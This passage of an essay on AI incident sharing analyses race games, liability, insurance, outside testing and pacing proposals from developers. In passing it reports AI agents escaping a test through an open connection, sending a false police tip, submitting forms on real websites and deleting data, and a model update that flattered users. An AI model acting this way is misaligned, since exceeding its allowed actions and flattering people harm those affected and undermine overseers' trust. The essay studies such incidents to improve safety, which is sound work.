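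The new procedure for overruled staff also ends inside the company, where executives had reportedly turned down the two employees who asked for more monitoring before July. An employee who loses the same argument now cannot use the procedure to appeal to an outside body. The dismissals of three safety employees, which became public about two weeks later, may also make staff hesitate to use it.

Even the fastest track would have made little difference to when the public heard about the false police tip. It would have required Anthropic to publish within about eight calendar days of discovering the tip, and the company took between 9 and 18. The public would have heard at most about ten days sooner, out of a total of 83 days.

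### The cryptography findings

The two companies handled another kind of discovery very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

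The companies test their models for exactly this ability, so this was not an accident. It matters here because two close rivals agreed on what to tell the public and what to hold back. Cooperation was easier than it would be after an accident, because neither company had a mistake to explain and the weaknesses threatened both of them along with everyone else.

Secrecy is also easier to defend in this case. An account of how an agent escaped from a test mainly helps people who run such tests, whereas an account of how to break a widely used form of encryption would help attackers until organisations had replaced it. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Keeping the method secret gives organisations more time to do this, though perhaps not much, since two companies found the weaknesses independently and a third could do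 the same.

The drawback is that the public has to trust the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. The companies also mention only "recent months", so outsiders cannot measure the delay between discovery and disclosure, although they can for the police tip.

Accident reports can involve a similar compromise. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that covered the government websites, the company withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case. It did so at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Other developers could still learn which four kinds of behaviour to look for, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, but they had less information to help them work out how to prevent them.

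### Other reasons to publish

Anthropic's search in July is the best evidence that sharing works between rivals. Anthropic twice said that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and the dates are consistent with this. Its reasons for publishing the results are less clear. It had told three outside organisations, any of which could have spoken to a journalist, and Hugging Face had already reported its own break-in to the police. Publishing first was therefore the safer course even for a company that cared only about its reputation.

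OpenAI was under even more pressure. By September it faced a subpoena from Alabama, and researchers had just exposed the wiki posts. Both companies were also preparing to go public while trying to assure governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a company has reason to reveal a problem before investors find it, but also to play it down. Anthropic said its October cases had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair for a tip that went to a spam folder, but the company was judging its own conduct.

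Outside review can correct for this. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information. Its agreement was for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI had limited its outside reviewers to one week in July.

This doesn't show that developers would keep sharing if the attention faded. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI said nothing publicly about its agents in May or June, when few people were asking.

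Nobody has measured whether accidents became rarer after July. The number of known accidents went up, but companies searching their old records would raise that number even if their systems were becoming safer.

Anthropic could start with its own tests. Its first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If its new safeguards had made no difference, an equally thorough search of the same number of similar runs would have about a 5% chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the tests had become safer. It would not show how much of the improvement came from OpenAI's warning, because Anthropic might eventually have found and fixed the open connection by itself.

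## Whether sharing changes the incentive to be careful

A company that reads about a rival's near miss learns more about the danger, but it may still decide that avoiding it would take too long. Sharing would do more for safety if it also changed that decision, by increasing the penalties for carelessness or the rewards for care. Nobody has measured such an effect among AI companies. The case that sharing has this effect rests on reasoning about incentives and on a few episodes from 2026.

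### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms are preparing competing AI systems, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are fast, each earns 2, because neither gets ahead and both have more accidents. If only one is fast, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 1 more by being fast, so both choose speed and earn 2, although both would prefer 3.

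Now suppose the firms share incident reports that reveal who has been careless, and a fast firm can lose 1.5 from this exposure. Whether it does depends largely on who imposes the penalty. Customers can punish a careless firm only by switching to a careful one, so when both firms are fast, neither loses anything, but a court or regulator can punish both.

| Who punishes a fast firm | Rival careful: be careful | Rival careful: be fast | Rival fast: be careful | Rival fast: be fast | Stable outcomes |
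|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both fast |
| Customers | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | Both careful, or both fast |
| Courts or regulators | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Both careful |

*What one firm earns, depending on its own choice and its rival's.*

If customers punish carelessness, two careful firms have no reason to change. Two fast firms don't either, because the payoff to a firm that slowed down alone would fall from 2 to 1. Shared reports can then keep a careful industry careful without making a careless one improve. If courts or regulators punish carelessness instead, a firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

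The customers' case assumes that a careful firm gains little when customers leave its rival. If those customers switched to the careful firm and were worth more than 1 to it, care would be the better choice even against a fast rival. Some would switch, but others might delay buying or find that the careful firm's product isn't ready.

The penalty must also be likely enough that the expected penalty is greater than the gain from being fast, which is 1. A regulator that catches one careless firm in five needs a penalty above 5, but if shared reports let it catch half of them, a penalty above 2 is enough. A firm that expects a penalty may stop writing reports, so reports from employees, customers and outside evaluators are more useful for catching careless firms than a firm's own.

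### What cooperation requires

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed a general version of this game while all three worked at OpenAI. They identified five conditions that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly:

- It trusts its rivals to do the same.
- It expects to gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- It loses little if it cooperates and a rival does not.
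- It gains little by exploiting a rival's cooperation.
- It expects to do badly if nobody cooperates.

In the two-firm game, customers who switch firms reduce what a firm gains by being fast when its rival is careful. Courts and regulators also reduce that gain, and they lower both firms' payoffs when both are fast.

Trust matters most when customers punish fast firms, because it is then stable for both firms to be careful or for both to be fast. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be careful. A firm expects to earn 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) by being careful and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by being fast. Being careful earns more only if *p* is above two-thirds. A firm that is 60% sure its rival will be careful will therefore be fast, even though it would be careful if it were certain. When nobody punishes a fast firm, trust makes no difference, because being fast earns more even against a rival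 who is certain to be careful.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues don't see them racing to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in an established industry bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, AI companies may need similar outside pressure more than they need goodwill. Like the race models, this argument assumes that being first brings a real advantage.

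### How sharing could encourage care

Reports can reduce the effort that safety takes. Once Anthropic knew from OpenAI's announcement what to look for, it needed only two days to find its own first incidents. In the game, though, the payoff a firm gives up by taking care has to fall by more than 1 before the firm changes its choice. For a developer, much of the burden of care is delay, and reading about a competitor's accident does not shorten a long test and may lead the developer to add another. Developers could also use whatever they save to push performance further, as some of the race models predict.

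Deployers are better placed than developers to benefit from shared incident reports. A hospital that learns an AI agent deleted data at another organisation can require human approval before its own agents delete anything, which takes little effort. Hospitals also seldom expect that the first one to adopt a system will take the whole market.

Sharing can also expose careless companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that reporting would increase scrutiny of developers and so push the less cautious ones to invest more in safety. The paper supports this with reasoning and comparisons to other industries, but does not measure the effect. The argument depends on readers being able to tell a careless company from a candid one. They cannot do this from the number of reports, and would need to know what safeguards were in place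 and how quickly staff reacted.

Regulators, journalists and large customers can follow each of the leading developers because there are so few. There are too many deployers to follow in this way, and a patient rarely knows which AI systems a hospital uses. Exposure of incidents is therefore likely to affect developers more than deployers, and mainly when their customers notice the harm.

Developers also compete for a small number of researchers, who may care about safety more than customers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in the practices. However, he is a chief executive with a reputation to promote, and his account concerns good practices that a company advertises more than accidents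 it would prefer to hide.

A company might also take more care if it knew that its rivals were doing so. This can work only if the company is willing to be careful when others are and believes what it hears. Incident reports are poor evidence on their own, because a rival that reports nothing may be either safe or secretive. Reports of accidents can even do harm by reducing a company's confidence that its rival is careful. If that confidence drops from 80% to 50%, it falls below the two-thirds threshold and the company speeds up.

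Amodei (2026) proposed a stronger form of assurance in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each developer with access like that of an employee, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic has begun to use such evaluators, but a developer gains full assurance only if all its serious rivals, including those in China, accept them too. Among deployers, no single bank or clinic could check on thousands of others, so they would need a common standard with audits.

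Incident data could help insurers charge careless companies more. Suppose half of an insurer's customers use AI agents carefully and lose an average of $20,000 each a year, while the other half are careless and lose $100,000 each. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge everyone at least $60,000, so a company saves nothing on its premium by being careful. If the insurer knew which precautions prevented losses, the careful companies could pay $80,000 less than the careless ones.

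Insurers are far from able to do this. Trout and colleagues report that most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning it is part of ordinary cyber and liability policies whose prices don't reflect it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

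In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled data from malpractice claims and turned them into advice on good practice. Trout and colleagues say this helped cause a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance more widely available. But medical procedures change slowly, whereas the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, a claim from two years ago involves agents that could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as those today's agents can handle. They therefore suggest that insurers also set prices by how well a system performs in tests.

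Insurers should find loss data more useful for deployers than for developers, because deployers are numerous and most of their losses are small enough to compare. There are only a few leading developers to study, and a fault in one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses for now. Regulators could use the same records to decide whom to inspect, but would also have to allow for how quickly the records go out of date.

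### How sharing could backfire

Competitors may learn from an incident report what a new model can do. In the race model, public knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster when capability matters a lot. Kolt and colleagues propose sending details of how a company trains its models only to the government, and sharing only information about risks, incidents and safeguards with other developers. This separation is incomplete because the information developers would share includes evidence of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or long-term planning, and Kolt and colleagues admit that a technique for controlling a model can also make it more useful.

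The best-known incident of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in, seems to have had the opposite effect on at least one rival. In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for wanting AI development to slow down: the break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors. He argues that every leading developer should behave as if the incident had been its own. This is the most direct evidence that a published incident changed what a competitor's leader thought about safety effort. However, it is his own account of his motives, and readers can't tell how much he would have changed his mind without the incident.

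Sharing could also lead each company to rely on others to look for problems. Suppose several companies use the same model, which may have a hidden fault. A test costs the company that runs it 1 and would reveal the fault to all of them. If nobody tests, each company expects to lose 3. A company on its own would certainly test. If there are two companies, each would prefer the other to test.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the companies can't agree on who will test, and all follow the same strategy, the stable result is for each to skip the test some of the time. Testing is worth its cost of 1 only if there is at least a one-third chance that all the others have skipped it. With two companies, each skips the test a third of the time, so the chance that neither tests is 1/9, or 11%. With five, each skips it about 76% of the time, and the chance that nobody tests rises to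 25%.

Deployers are more exposed to this danger than developers, because thousands of them depend on the same few models and each can assume that another would have noticed a fault. There is no good evidence yet of how often this happens. A sharing system could reduce the problem by assigning tests to particular members. Some faults exist at only one company, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, which other companies could not have found however careful they were.

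Companies could also use a safety agreement to weaken competition. The payoffs in the two-firm game would fit a price war equally well, with high prices in place of care and low prices in place of speed. Both firms would then gain by agreeing to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. Askell and colleagues make the same comparison and note that antitrust law exists to protect price competition. They distinguish it from a race to cut safety, which harms the public as well as the companies. Developers can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else.

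This distinction is harder to apply to speed, because a delay can both protect the public and preserve the leader's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Sharing incident reports is easier to defend. Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, government officials and independent experts would also see the reports, which would make it harder for companies to use the sharing to conceal a cartel.

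The most immediate danger may be that disclosure replaces enforcement. In the game, a firm that faces a fine of 1.5 chooses care. If politicians dropped the fine because the firms had promised to publish reports, only customers could punish carelessness, and two fast firms could stay fast indefinitely. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. They suggest that nuclear power's inspection body has done better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme partly because a regulator that can impose real sanctions backs it.

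American AI policy in late 2026 relied heavily on promises. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the White House accord of September is voluntary, though President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that by the start of December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. This does not prove that the accord displaced a law, because Congress might have passed nothing anyway.

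### Liability, insurance and outside testing

Governments and insurers can also directly change the incentive to be careful. Most measures they could use do not require shared incident reports, although several would work better with them.

| Measure | How it affects the safety decision | Does it need shared incident data? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A careless company pays for the harm it causes | No, but courts need good records of the case |
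| Insurance conditions | Careless companies pay more or lose their cover | Yes, though test results can partly replace it |
| Outside testing | A company can't gain time by releasing an unsafe model | Not to begin with, but it helps testers choose what to test |
| Agreed pacing | A company can't get ahead by skipping a required wait | No for a fixed wait, but somebody must verify compliance |

Liability has the advantage of applying to every careless company, even one with no careful competitors. Shared reports could strengthen it, because a company that ignored a warning would find it harder to argue that an accident was unforeseeable. But this also gives company lawyers a reason to advise against joining a reporting scheme.

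The main weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the cost. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to disasters of this size.

Insurance spreads losses from accidents, but it can also make a company less careful because the company has less to lose. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. Trout and colleagues present this as a problem that insurance could solve, but it also shows that the fear of losses makes deployers cautious. An insurance policy without conditions would remove some of that fear.

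Insurers can preserve the incentive to be careful by requiring regular tests or audits. Trout and colleagues also want them to ask for a structured technical investigation before they settle a major claim, which would add to the incident data that insurers use. For catastrophes too large for ordinary insurers, they raise the possibility of a mutual insurer for developers, similar to those that cover nuclear plants. Developers mostly lack a financial reason to warn their competitors today, but members of a mutual would have one because they help pay for one another's accidents.

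Outside testing can prevent accidents, but how well it works depends largely on who chooses the tester. An AI auditor that depends on developers for its income would be tempted to be lenient, like the New York garages that tested their own customers' cars. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that leading developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also proposes rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

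Testers can start without incident reports, but they may test for the wrong things. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update did not measure flattery, so an outsider running the same tests would have missed it too. Reports of past incidents help testers add the missing tests.

### Slowing down together

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies warn that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to control them. They add that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is the problem in the two-firm game. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171.

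The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In the version of the game with two stable outcomes, this common knowledge is valuable in itself, because a firm is more likely to be careful if it knows that people at rival firms want the same thing. But the signatories were employees, and most of them do not decide when their company releases a model.

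On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one, and limits on models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that companies would have to disclose serious incidents and that testers could block training as well as releases. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

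Amodei also announced that Anthropic would unilaterally wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on more capable ones, though safety and security staff may use it during that time. He said Anthropic would also delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no incident had caused the delay. In the game, Anthropic is accepting some of the disadvantage of being careful while its rivals may be fast. The size of its offer suggests how much a company will give up in that position.

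Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add at most 12 weeks in total, while the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by this rough calculation the law might come close to his goal, but Anthropic's voluntary wait would not.

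A regulator could enforce a fixed waiting period without shared incident data if someone, such as an embedded evaluator, could confirm when a company finished training a model and what it then used the model for. The limits tied to safety would be much harder to apply without incident reports, because the regulator would have to judge whether safety had kept pace with capability, and a model's accidents and near misses are some of the best evidence of that.

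David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company was shaping the rules to suit itself. He said the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen). He is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

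According to Parekh, the law that Amodei outlined would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would exempt most start-ups and nearly all makers of custom models, but it would still burden a small company trying to catch up with the leaders, which is the kind of competitor the leaders have most reason to fear. The exemption would also leave out small models that anyone can download and modify, which safety advocates worry about too.

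Anthropic's voluntary delays are some evidence against the charge, since a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would not burden itself first. But the delays may have cost it little. Parekh reports that its shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though this is weak evidence either way. The motive also matters less than the effect, because a rule can help the company that proposed it and still prevent accidents. Legislators could answer much of Sacks's objection by making the cost of compliance depend on a company's size and its models' capabilities.

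The objection is weaker against incident sharing. A short report costs far less than an audit, and a small company would receive many more warnings than it wrote. Kolt and colleagues propose that only contributors be able to read the reports. Under that rule, a truthful statement that nothing had happened would need to count as a contribution, or start-ups with no incidents to report would be shut out.
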